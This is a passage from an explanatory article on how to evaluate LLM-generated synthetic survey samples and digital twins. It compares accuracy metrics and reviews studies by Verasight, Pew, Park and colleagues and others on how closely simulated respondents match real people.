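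The Wasserstein distance cannot show whether a simulator gets most people slightly wrong or a few completely wrong, because it compares only the distributions of answers. The simulator that turns two opponents into supporters produces 5,5,2,2,3,3,4,4,5,5, which is the same set of answers as C's.

Transport researchers need a measure for tables of trips between zones, and many use the common part of commuters. Lenormand, Bassolas and Ramasco (2015), in *Systematic comparison of trip distribution laws and models*, define it as

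CPC = 2 Σ min(T, S) / (Σ T + Σ S),

where T is the real and S the simulated number of trips between a pair of zones, and the sums run over all pairs. It is 1 when the tables are identical and 0 when they have no trips in common. When both tables contain the same number of trips, it equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them. In the earlier example of towns A and B, the separate and mixed tables have 100 of their 200 trips in common, so the CPC is 0.5, although the road counts, and therefore the GEH statistic, match perfectly.

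The CPC counts a trip that ends one street too far away as a complete miss, just like a trip to the other side of the city. Lenormand and colleagues therefore also apply it to distances, by counting the trips in each 2 km band. This version measures whether trips have realistic lengths, but a simulation that sent every commuter ten kilometres north instead of ten kilometres south would still get a perfect score.

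Errors in different groups of people can cancel out, just as errors on different roads can. Suppose half of a population is urban and half rural, and that 80% of urban and 40% of rural residents support a policy, so 60% support it overall. A simulation that gives 60% for both groups has the right total, and so does one that gives 95% and 25%. The first removes the disagreement and the second exaggerates it. Subgroup error, which is any of these measures calculated separately for each group, detects both. Huang and Lee found that the mean absolute errors of three language models on vaccine safety were between 1.4 and 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats. But each further division leaves fewer real people to compare with, and a breakdown by region doesn't show differences between the old and young people in each region.

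### Matching every question and describing nobody

The simulated people in a synthetic sample usually answer many questions, and researchers often score each question separately and average the scores. A simulation can get a perfect average and still contain many people whose combinations of answers don't occur in the real population.

Suppose 100 residents vote on a road toll and a new car park. Fifty want only the toll and 50 want only the car park. A simulation that decides each answer separately, with a 50% chance of yes, will produce about 25 people who want both, 25 who want neither, 25 who want only the toll and 25 who want only the car park. Support for each proposal is about 50%, which matches the real vote. But a council that used the simulation to estimate how many residents would back both as a package would get about 25, when the true number is zero.

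Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, therefore compare the correlations between questions. They average the answers to each question within each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, and calculate how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlate across the groups. They then compare the correlations in the real and simulated answers by their pattern and by their root mean square error, because either measure alone can mislead. For example, if the real correlations for three pairs of questions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the simulated ones are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the pattern matches perfectly, but the simulated groups are far more consistent in their opinions than real groups. The root mean square error, which is 0.43 here, detects this.

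The method uses group averages, so it does not detect what happens inside a group. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proves that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each group leaves the score unchanged. A shuffled respondent might combine one person's religion with another's view of abortion and a third's trust in the police. In the paper's test on the World Values Survey, a program that drew every answer independently within each group scored 0.994, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.995 against each other.

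Correlations between questions, computed across individual respondents, detect this kind of shuffling. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares them for all 2,278 pairs of 68 questions. A simulation can match every pair and still get combinations of three or more answers wrong. Suppose there are three yes-or-no questions and four equally common kinds of people, who say either no to everything or yes to exactly two questions. Half of them say yes to each question, and no pair of questions is correlated. A simulation that produces all eight possible combinations equally often matches every question and every pair, but half of its respondents give a combination that no real person gives.

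Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap compares complete sets of answers. It measures the distance between each real person and the simulated person whose answers are most similar. It then divides the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the most similar other real person. A result of 1 means the simulated people resemble the real ones as closely as another human sample would, and a higher result means some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

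A companion measure uses the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one, and rises when a simulation contains people unlike anyone in the human sample. In the example of the toll and the car park, every real resident has an exact simulated counterpart, so only this measure would detect the impossible residents. If a simulation produces only typical people, each of them has a close real match, but unusual real people have no close simulated match. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on two American surveys. All six left a coverage gap, and some also showed this narrowing towards typical people.

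Even the coverage gap does not test a digital twin, because swapping complete sets of answers between people of the same kind leaves the gap unchanged.

### Knowing a person or knowing people in general

Two studies that report a correlation between people and their twins may measure very different things. One may calculate it across people for a single question, and the other across questions for a single person. In the table below, four people rate their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the person's answer, then their twin's.

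| | I lock my door at night | I like meeting friends | I enjoy public speaking | I would try skydiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 7 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Ben | 7, 5 | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Chloe | 5, 7 | 4, 6 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Dev | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The correlation between person and twin is exactly 1 along each row and 0 down each column. The columns give 0 because Ana's and Ben's twins score no higher on average than Chloe's and Dev's, even though Ana and Ben agree more strongly than Chloe and Dev. The rows match because nearly everybody is keener on locking doors than on skydiving, and a language model can learn that without any information about Ana.

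Psychologists met this problem when they studied how well people judge one another's personalities. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowing the typical person, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing the particular person. To measure distinctive accuracy, researchers first subtract the average answer to each question. In the table, the averages are 6, 5, 3 and 2. After subtraction, Ana and Ben are one point above average on every question, and Chloe and Dev are one point below. The twins have the right sign for two of the four people, which is what guessing would achieve on average.

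Published correlations between agents and people are not directly comparable if some are calculated across people and others across questions. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.20 between twins and people, calculated across people. Park and colleagues found a much higher one for their interview-based agents, but Peng and colleagues point out that it was calculated across questions. They argue that researchers more often need the correlation across people, for example to find out who is more likely to buy a product. The correlation across questions is useful for predicting which of several products a given person would prefer, but then the twin should have to predict this better than the average person's ranking does.

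Correlation across people can also improve without accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographic facts alone say 3 for both, and twins built from detailed records say 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the detailed twins show which person feels less in control.

### Good predictions are less varied than people

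A narrow spread is a fault in a synthetic poll, but it can be right when predicting individuals. When little is known about a person, the guess with the smallest expected error is close to the average. If predictions correlate with real answers at 0.5, squared error is smallest when the predictions' standard deviation is half that of the answers. Matching the human standard deviation would improve the distribution but make the individual predictions worse. Huang and Lee saw this narrowing in an ordinary statistical model fitted to the same six facts about each respondent. Its predictions had 71% of the human variance on one question and 83% on the other.

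This tension causes trouble for weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement on rating scales. In its usual form it is

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error if the same answers went to people at random).

A and B both have a kappa of 0, and C has a kappa of 1 − 0.8 / 4.0 = 0.80. C's upward shift lowers its kappa but not its correlation. However, kappa can rise while predictions get worse. For unbiased predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the ten people's answers, doubling the spread from half the human level to the full level raises the mean squared error from 1.5 to 2.0 and raises kappa from 0.4 to 0.5. Huang and Lee compared prompts in 24 ways, and kappa rose in 23 of them. In eight of those 23, the squared error rose too, so the gain came from more varied predictions, not better ones. Researchers who report kappa should therefore also report the squared error.

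Transport modellers can avoid the tension by predicting probabilities instead of single answers. If 100 commuters like the one in the earlier example each have a 55% chance of driving and a 45% chance of taking the bus, adding up the probabilities gives 55 drivers. If the modeller instead assigns each commuter to the most likely option, all 100 drive. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, warn that this practice, common in machine learning, can leave a less popular option with no users at all. A language model agent that always gives its most likely answer can create the same problem.

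Correct shares can hide errors about individuals. To find these errors, transport modellers group people by the option they chose and tabulate the average probability the model gave each option within each group. For the 100 commuters, the model gave driving an average probability of 55% both among those who drove and among those who took the bus. Its predicted shares are exactly right, but its probabilities don't distinguish drivers from bus riders.

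The Brier score puts this into one number. For each person, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0, then averages over people. The model that gives everyone a 55% chance of driving scores 0.495, barely better than the 0.5 from giving each option 50%. A model that gave a 90% chance to whatever each commuter really did would score 0.02. Its predicted share of drivers would be 54%, one point below the true share, which the first model matches exactly, so comparing only shares would favour the wrong model for predicting individuals.

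### What should a score be compared with?

An accuracy of 0.70 is only 0.10 better than chance on the ten people's scale, where random answers score 0.60 on average. Answering 1 for everybody scores 0.50, and the worst possible set of answers scores 0.20. Peng and colleagues found that random answers reached an accuracy of 0.629 across their studies, so the useful part of the scale ran only from 0.629 to 1.

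Random answers are a weaker test for distributions, because real answers are sometimes evenly spread. Those of the ten people are exactly so, and a large set of random answers would match them almost perfectly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing simulations of group answers, score a model by

S = 100 × (1 − TV of the model / TV of evenly spread answers).

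It has the same form as the skill score for transport forecasts, but the baseline is an even spread instead of no change. The denominator would be 0 for the ten people, and Hu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the denominator over a whole dataset. Ten of the 45 models they tested scored below 0, which means that their answers were further from the human answers than an even spread would have been.

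Giving everyone the average is a harder baseline to beat because it uses knowledge of the population. Simulator A does this for the ten people, and B, despite its matching answers, only equals it on accuracy. For questions without a scale, the baseline gives everyone the most common answer, as in the earlier comparison with the General Social Survey. For distributions, a researcher can use the overall human distribution for every group or condition. *Beyond Averages* (2026) did this for the quantities people buy under different promotions. The repeated distribution was closer to the human answers than any of the language models were, even though some models came close to the human averages.

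Both baselines show whether a simulation is better than something simple, while a second human sample shows how good it could be. Two samples of real people from the same population will differ by chance, and this difference is the noise floor. If opinion is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, two random samples of 100 people will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, and two samples of 1,000 by about 2. Two samples of 15, which can be all a survey has for a narrowly defined group, will differ by about 15 points. An error no larger than the noise floor is not evidence against a simulation. If a simulation comes much closer to a sample than a second sample would, it has probably copied some of that sample's random variation.

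Two samples of only ten people can differ substantially by chance. If these ten came from a large population whose answers were evenly spread, another ten from that population would typically be at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.6, so C's 0.8 would be weak evidence of a fault. With 1,000 people in each sample, the distance expected by chance would be about 0.06, and 0.8 would be strong evidence of a fault.

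Two samples of real people can produce very different trip tables. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) drew two separate samples of 500 mobile phone users in Shanghai. The common part of commuters between the samples was only 0.297 when they divided the city into large cells, and 0.045 with the smallest cells. So few people travel between any two small areas that the samples share hardly any trips. A simulation that scored 0.04 on the smallest cells would be far below the ideal of 1, but it would match the first sample nearly as well as the second sample does.

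The noise floor applies to distributions. For predictions of individuals, the corresponding reference is how often people give the same answer when asked again.

### Which measure for which failure?

| Measure | Failure it detects | Failure it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Answers too high or too low overall | Wrong spread or shape; wrong individuals |
| Ratio of standard deviations | People too alike or too different | Wrong average or shape; wrong individuals |
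| Wasserstein distance | Wrong average, spread or shape on an ordered scale | Wrong individuals; whether many people are slightly wrong or a few are very wrong |
| Total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wrong shares of each answer | How far apart the answers are; wrong individuals |
| Common part of commuters | Trips between the wrong places | Whether a misplaced trip is nearly right; who makes each trip |
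| Subgroup error | Errors that cancel between groups | Wrong individuals within a group; differences inside it |
| Correlations between questions, from group averages | Groups whose opinions fit together wrongly | Impossible combinations of answers within a group |
| Correlations between questions, from individual answers | Pairs of answers that go together wrongly | Patterns across three or more questions; which person has which answers |
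| Respondent coverage gap | Real people with no similar simulated person | Simulated people unlike anyone real, without its companion measure; which person has which answers |
| Individual accuracy | Large errors about each person | Whether the score comes from knowing people or from guessing the average |
| Correlation across people | Failure to tell people apart on a question | Answers too high, too low or too narrow |
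| Correlation across questions | Wrong order of answers within a person | Whether the twin knows the person or only the typical person |
| Weighted kappa | Wrong order, and answers too high or too low | Whether a rise comes from smaller errors or more varied answers |
| Brier score | Probabilities that fit individuals badly | Whether errors add up to wrong overall shares |

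## How closely do synthetic survey samples match the public?

Synthetic samples can come within a few points of real polls on questions that pollsters ask often, such as whether people approve of the president. On newer questions they can be more than ten points off. They also usually show less disagreement than exists among the public. They are less accurate for groups such as Republicans or older people than for the population as a whole. For some groups, a language model is less accurate than assuming that the group thinks like everybody else.

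### Close averages and missing disagreement

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. They reported a mismatch about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as real participants in the American National Election Studies and rate how warmly those people felt towards various social and political groups. ChatGPT's ratings were close to the participants' on average but varied too little, and the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later.

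Later studies also found too little variation. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a 2026 working paper in which Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three surveys of expected inflation. The models came within a percentage point of the average expectation. But in the human surveys, 44% to 70% of people gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, and almost none of the simulated people did.

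*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares 2,012 participants in the World Values Survey with simulated counterparts. For one question, both groups rated how justifiable it is to avoid paying a fare on public transport, on a scale where 1 means never. Real people averaged 1.80, while simulated people averaged 1.44 under one method of generating answers and 1.03 under another. Because 1 is the lowest possible answer, an average of 1.03 means that at least 97% of the simulated people answered "never", leaving almost no variation for a transport operator to use in planning ticket inspections.

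Across 27 questions, the average error was 0.40 standard deviations with the first method and 0.37 with the second. The paper describes errors of this size as moderate similarity by conventional benchmarks. Those benchmarks are too loose for opinion polls, because 0.40 standard deviations is 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

### Comparisons with real polls

Since 2025, the survey company Verasight has published comparisons of synthetic samples with its own polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic samples perform badly, but its reports include error measurements that other researchers can try to reproduce.

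In the first comparison, Verasight weighted 1,500 real and 1,500 generated responses in the same way. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results. The models missed Donald Trump's approval rating and the national vote for Congress by 4 to 23 points. Two samples of 1,500 real people would typically differ by about 1.5 points, so even the best model's error was well above what sampling alone would produce. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did. Pollsters need those answers to find out whether voters have heard of a new proposal.

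The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and the error for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump was 15 points. A sample of 1,500 US adults contains roughly 180 Black respondents, and two samples that size would differ by only about 4 points by chance. Some smaller groups had errors of around 30 points, but chance could account for part of those, because a group that makes up 1% of the sample has only 15 members.

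GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, came closest to the human answers in the first comparison, ahead of the later and more capable o3 and GPT-5. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tested GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and information about each person's voting record and attitudes. The reasoning and added information did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. On immigration, the result was off by 11.3 points.

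In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 US adults. This kept the company from choosing questions it expected the model to fail on. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) then had GPT-5.2 answer as the same people, based on their demographic traits. The synthetic answers failed to match the human patterns on both political and non-political subjects. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares the two sets of answers question by question, including answers that people chose but the model almost never gave.

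The most detailed personas did better on some questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments that copied methods popular in the industry. One setup, called THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on the vote for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, its error reached 12.8 points.

The good results are weak evidence that the agents can predict opinion. News sites publish approval ratings every week, so a model may have seen recent ones in training, and approval usually changes slowly. Companies can look up the president's approval rating, so they would mostly use a synthetic sample for questions that nobody has polled, and THESEUS was least reliable on those questions. Verasight later found that synthetic data predicted the 2026 Senate races with an error of 8.3 points, compared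 with 6.4 for polling averages.

Morris and colleagues also found that 5,000 agents were no more accurate than 500. Adding agents reduces only the random part of the error. A poll of 5,000 real people has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and a company could report the same margin for a synthetic poll of 5,000 agents that is 12 points wrong. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) lists 23 studies of whether synthetic samples match the overall distribution of answers, but only two of whether the samples' stated uncertainty is right.

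The Pew Research Center, a large non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, by Smith and five colleagues at Pew, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Pew also depends on interviewing people, and says so openly, but its findings agree with those of academic researchers who sell no surveys.

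### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Smith and colleagues found that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In their chapter on public opinion, they also report that the synthetic samples made some answers look nearly universal. In an earlier summary of the research, Pew found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much the public disagrees.

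A simulation can understate disagreement within groups while exaggerating differences between them. In the earlier example, 80% of urban and 40% of rural residents support a policy. A simulation that gives 100% and 20% doubles the gap between the groups but leaves less disagreement inside each one. It has no urban opponents, although a fifth of real urban residents oppose the policy.

Morris and colleagues found the opposite error. Their twins' results for party groups were 10 to 14 points off and too close to an even split. In the same example, this would be like giving 68% for urban residents and 52% for rural ones. The two studies used different models, profiles and questions, so it's hard to say why their errors went in different directions. A short persona, in which party or race stands out, may encourage the model to produce a caricature, while a long one may make the most important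 facts less prominent among many others.

Some simulations also get the direction of differences between groups wrong. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares personas with a human survey on eight policy questions in South Korea. The average error for a group was 29 points, and on six of the eight questions at least one simulated group was close to 0% or 100%. In 110 comparisons between groups, the personas put the right group ahead in 49 and the wrong one in 51, with 10 ties. Small differences in the human survey could have arisen by chance, but the personas did no better on the 39 comparisons where the human difference was more than 5 points, getting 14 right and 19 wrong. On one environmental question, people aged 60 and over were slightly more supportive than people in their twenties, but the oldest personas were the least supportive.

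Agents' errors in estimating the differences between groups can go in any direction, so a researcher can't correct them with a fixed rule such as halving every difference. The researcher needs human answers from each group to know which correction to make, and collecting them removes much of the saving from using agents.

Synthetic samples are least accurate for groups that are hard to survey, which are also the groups where they are most tempting to use, because finding enough members is expensive. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy deteriorated substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested five open-source models on 15 groups defined by combinations of traits and found that the models simulated marginalised groups poorly.

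Both studies also found that the results depended on how the researchers wrote the persona. When Kennedy and colleagues gave a model the same facts about each respondent in the same words but in a different order, some estimates of overall opinion changed by ten points or more. A researcher who doesn't know the real result can't tell which order is best.

### One answer for every group

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compares eleven language model simulators with a baseline that uses the survey's overall result for every group. It expresses the accuracy of each prediction as a number of real respondents. A prediction worth 15 respondents is about as accurate as a survey of 15 randomly chosen members of the group. The last column of the table gives the typical error of a survey of that size on a yes-or-no question that divides the group evenly.

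| Prediction for a group, across twenty groups | Worth in respondents | Typical error of such a survey |
|---|---|---|
| The overall result for every group | 15 | 13 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, without the overall result | 27 | 10 points |
| The overall result plus the difference that Fable 5.2 predicts | 116 | 5 points |
| Fable 5.2 with the overall result in its prompt | 163 | 4 points |

Without help, Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, did somewhat better than the baseline on average. But for broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close to the national average, the baseline was as accurate as a survey of 179 respondents, while the best simulator was only as accurate as a survey of 34. A company using such a simulator would therefore have misled its clients less by reporting the same figure for men and women than by reporting the simulator's separate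 results.

The third row shows that the model's estimates still contain useful information about groups. Suppose the model estimates that 70% of the public and 80% of women support a policy, but a real survey finds 60% support among the public. The model's estimate is 10 points too high for the public and probably too high for women. Adding the predicted 10-point difference to the real 60% gives 70% for women and cancels the error shared by the two estimates.

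The subtraction helps more when the two errors are more closely correlated. If they are about the same size and have a correlation of r, it multiplies the squared error by 2(1 − r). The paper found correlations between 0.68 and 0.89, which should make each prediction worth 1.6 to 4.5 times as much. The measured gains were between 1.9 and 4.9 times.

This method needs a real survey, which limits its value. A poll of 1,000 adults already contains about 500 women, so a prediction as informative as responses from 163 women adds little. It would add far more for a group with only 20 members in the poll if the model were as accurate for that group as it is on average, but the results for Black Republicans suggest that it may not be.

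Other evidence on personas is mixed. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-weight models with more than 70,000 US answers to the World Values Survey. Adding personas did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply for a few questions and under-represented groups. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that, across five datasets and three models, personas helped when the researchers built them from enough records of people's behaviour and matched them to the right demographic group. It tested groups defined by a single trait, such as age or sex, so it doesn't show whether the method works for combinations such as older Black men.

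### Why separate agents crowd onto one answer

Researchers usually build a synthetic sample by running the model once for each simulated person and adding up the answers. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) argues that this procedure is one reason synthetic samples show less disagreement than the public does.

One study used short profiles of 2,414 real Turkish participants in the World Values Survey, based on their demographics and answers. It tested two ways of having a model respond to a situation with a list of possible reactions. In one, 40 agents with different profiles each chose a reaction. In the other, the model estimated the whole population's distribution in a single response, giving a probability for each reaction, a technique called verbalized sampling. The most popular reaction had an average share of 69% when the agents chose separately and 36% when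 the model estimated the distribution.

The same model gave both results. It can describe a varied population when asked about the whole group, but when asked about a single person, it tends to give the answer that seems most reasonable. If that answer is the same for nearly every profile, nearly every agent gives it. Raising the temperature does not help. When Özkan varied it from 0.3 to 1.3, the spread of answers stayed at about half the human level. He explains that temperature makes the choice within a single run more random, but the problem is that runs for different people are too similar.

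The crowding was worst in situations with one answer that most people would call correct, but it also occurred with matters of taste. On food preferences, the agents' most popular choice had a 96% share. The crowding fits earlier research in which personas worked better on questions where people largely agree, which *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If 95% of the public give the same answer, agents that all give that answer are nearly right.

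The comparison between 36% and 69% does not show which figure is closer to the truth, because Özkan had no human answers for those situations. To compare the agents with a real result, he had them vote in a past Turkish national election on the basis of their values, without telling the model which party they preferred. The largest party won 42.6% of the real vote and 88.0% of the agents' vote. The vote shares that the model gave directly were very close to the official result, but Özkan attributes this to recall, since the election took place before the model's training ended.

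He also compared both methods with real survey answers, using three models from different developers. Asking for the whole distribution raised the score by 7 to 10 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match (100 times one minus the total variation distance). But the standard deviation rose from 0.40–0.56 times the human figure to 1.26–1.37 times, so the simulated answers now varied too much instead of too little. Mathematically narrowing the distribution while keeping its average brought the ratio down to 1.11 and raised the score by another 2 points.

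Adding a backstory lowered the score by 10 or 11 points and narrowed the spread of answers further, to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human level, apparently because the model began to play a character. Plainer profiles did contain useful information. Those Özkan built from five of a person's values predicted ten other attitudes better than demographic facts alone did, though only by about 3 points.

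Asking a model for a distribution produces percentages, but a researcher who wants simulated people must also assign an opinion to each person. Özkan gets the percentages first, then gives each profile an answer that fits both the profile and the total. This takes one model call per question, however large the population. Because the method fixes the totals, any error shifts to the groups and individuals. In Özkan's tests, the model's predictions for groups were less accurate than using its national distribution for every group.

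### What "90% of human reliability" measures

The strongest favourable result comes from market research. For *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), researchers from the statistics consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive simulated 57 surveys of personal care products, in which 9,300 people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product.

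When the researchers asked the models for a number, the ratings were bunched too closely together, so they let each agent answer in a sentence or two. A program compared the meaning of each answer with reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and turned the similarities into probabilities. An agent that wrote "I might try it if it were cheaper" would get most of its probability in the middle of the scale. Like Özkan's method, this replaces a single choice with a distribution, but for each agent.

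The researchers reported that the method reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. They estimated that reliability by splitting each survey's respondents at random into two halves, rather than asking the same people twice, and correlating the products' average ratings between the halves. The agents' averages correlated with the human ones 90% as strongly as the two halves did with each other. The figure therefore describes how well the agents tell popular products from unpopular ones, not whether they can predict a particular customer's answer.

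A score of 90% also doesn't mean that the agents are 90% of the way to perfection, because a perfect simulation would score more than 100%. Each survey has about 160 people, so each half has only about 80, and its averages contain a good deal of chance error. Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.70 (an invented figure). A simulation that predicted every product's true average would correlate with one half at √0.70, or about 0.84, because only one of the two sets of averages would contain chance errors. It would score 0.84/0.70, or about 120%. A simulation that scores 90% would correlate with the half at 0.63 and with the true averages at about 0.75, which would still be very useful to a company choosing which of 57 ideas to develop.

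The distributions also matched well. The researchers scored the match as one minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares. The score was above 0.85, so the largest gap was typically under 15 percentage points. Simulator C, whose ratings were mostly one point too high, would score 0.80. A gap of 15 percentage points may not matter for ranking products, but it matters a great deal to a company estimating how many people will buy a product.

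Removing the demographic details from the personas slightly improved the match of distributions but reduced the agents' ability to rank the products to about half of the human level. One possible reason is that most of the products had similar, fairly favourable ratings, so a simulation that rated them all alike could match the distributions without identifying which products people preferred. Huang and Lee found a similar conflict in their work on vaccine attitudes, where prompts that improved agreement with individuals could worsen the match of distributions. A company that chooses its personas by one of these scores should therefore check the other as well.

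## Do digital twins predict the answers of the people they copy?

Digital twins predict a person's answers fairly well when the questions are close to what their makers already know about that person. On new kinds of question, they are barely more accurate than agents given only the person's demographic facts, though they are somewhat better at predicting which people will give higher answers than others. Two early studies reported high scores, but the largest later test reported low ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured success and which questions they chose.

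### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for two hours about their life, family, work, health and politics. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each transcript in a prompt and had it predict that person's answers. The participants took the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

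In the best-known result, the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own two weeks later. People repeated 81% of their 177 answers on average, and the agents matched 69% of the original answers. For each person, the researchers divided the agent's share by the person's own, then averaged the ratios. If someone repeated 144 answers and their agent matched 122, the ratio is 122/144, or 0.85. This adjustment is sensible, since an agent can hardly be expected to predict answers that people don't give reliably themselves.

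In November 2026 the researchers released a revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with new results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview, such as whether the person was born in the United States. Keeping those questions would have raised the interview agents' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%. The main text now reports accuracy next to people's own consistency and no longer divides accuracy by consistency.

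### What the division hides

A simulation that uses no information about individuals also gets a high ratio, so a ratio of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The table uses the revised figures. Its last column scores each agent on a scale where 0% matches always giving the most common answer and 100% matches people's consistency with their own answers, much like the skill score for transport forecasts.

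| Information about the person | Answers matched | Divided by people's consistency | Progress from most common answer to people's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 77% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% | 50% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

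On this scale the interview took the agents halfway, which is a real achievement but far from 88%.

The division also gives agents high scores on easy questions. With GPT-4o, the agents matched 94% of people's answers about whether a police officer may strike a citizen who has used obscene language. People were no more consistent than that, so the agents' ratio was a perfect 1.0. But the correlation between the agents' and people's answers was −0.01, so the agents did not identify who held the unusual view.

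As with the purchase surveys, the ratio can exceed 100%. If a person answers yes on 80% of occasions and no on the rest, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 118%. The ratio can also be too low, because people who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are. Park and colleagues found some sign of this, as their participants were more consistent over two weeks on 108 of 131 questions than published estimates of the survey's reliability imply.

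### What the agents learned from the interviews

An agent can match an answer because the person gave it during the interview, even if the interviewer never asked that question. Someone who mentions having been on disability benefits for 17 years has in effect answered a question about whether they have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues used a language model to check for this in the transcripts of 200 participants. The transcripts contained the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and contained or implied the answers to 41%. They contained or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. The agents also matched people's answers far better on facts than on attitudes. On questions that the transcript gave no clear basis for answering, the agents still beat the demographic agents by about five points.

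Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

In economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much of a sum to give to a stranger, the interview agents did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. Both methods missed people's choices by 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

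The agents also matched the overall distribution of participants' answers less closely than the public 2022 General Social Survey did. Total variation distance from the participants' answers was 0.106 for the best agents and 0.071 for the survey. The agents were better at predicting individuals, matching 71.8% of answers, while giving everyone the survey's most common answer matched 56.3% on the same questions. A researcher who wants the percentages for a question that a recent public survey has asked should therefore take them from the survey, and use agents, if at all, to predict who gives which answer.

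Four of the five experiments produced a clear effect among the participants, and the 2024 agents reproduced the same four. The agents' effect sizes correlated with the human ones at 0.98 in 2024 and 0.91 in the revision. With only five experiments, though, the confidence interval for the 0.91 runs from 0.14 to 0.99. The revised interview agents typically exaggerated effects by a factor of 5.2. In an experiment on how people feel about missing a bonus after a fair or an unfair procedure, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations among people and 2.84 among their agents.

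Three of the researchers, including Park, later founded Simile, and two others have stakes in companies that sell simulations. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed, and the revision openly discusses the weaknesses.

### Twin-2K-500

The other early study, by Toubia and colleagues, produced the Twin-2K-500 dataset and appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2025. Its 500 questions include 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgment. The twins' accuracy on held-out questions was about 72%. That is 88% of the participants' own consistency, which implies that people matched their own answers about 82% of the time.

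These figures measure something different from the interview figures, though the two sets look almost the same. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Toubia and colleagues used the individual accuracy score, which gives partial credit for near misses and high scores to random answers.

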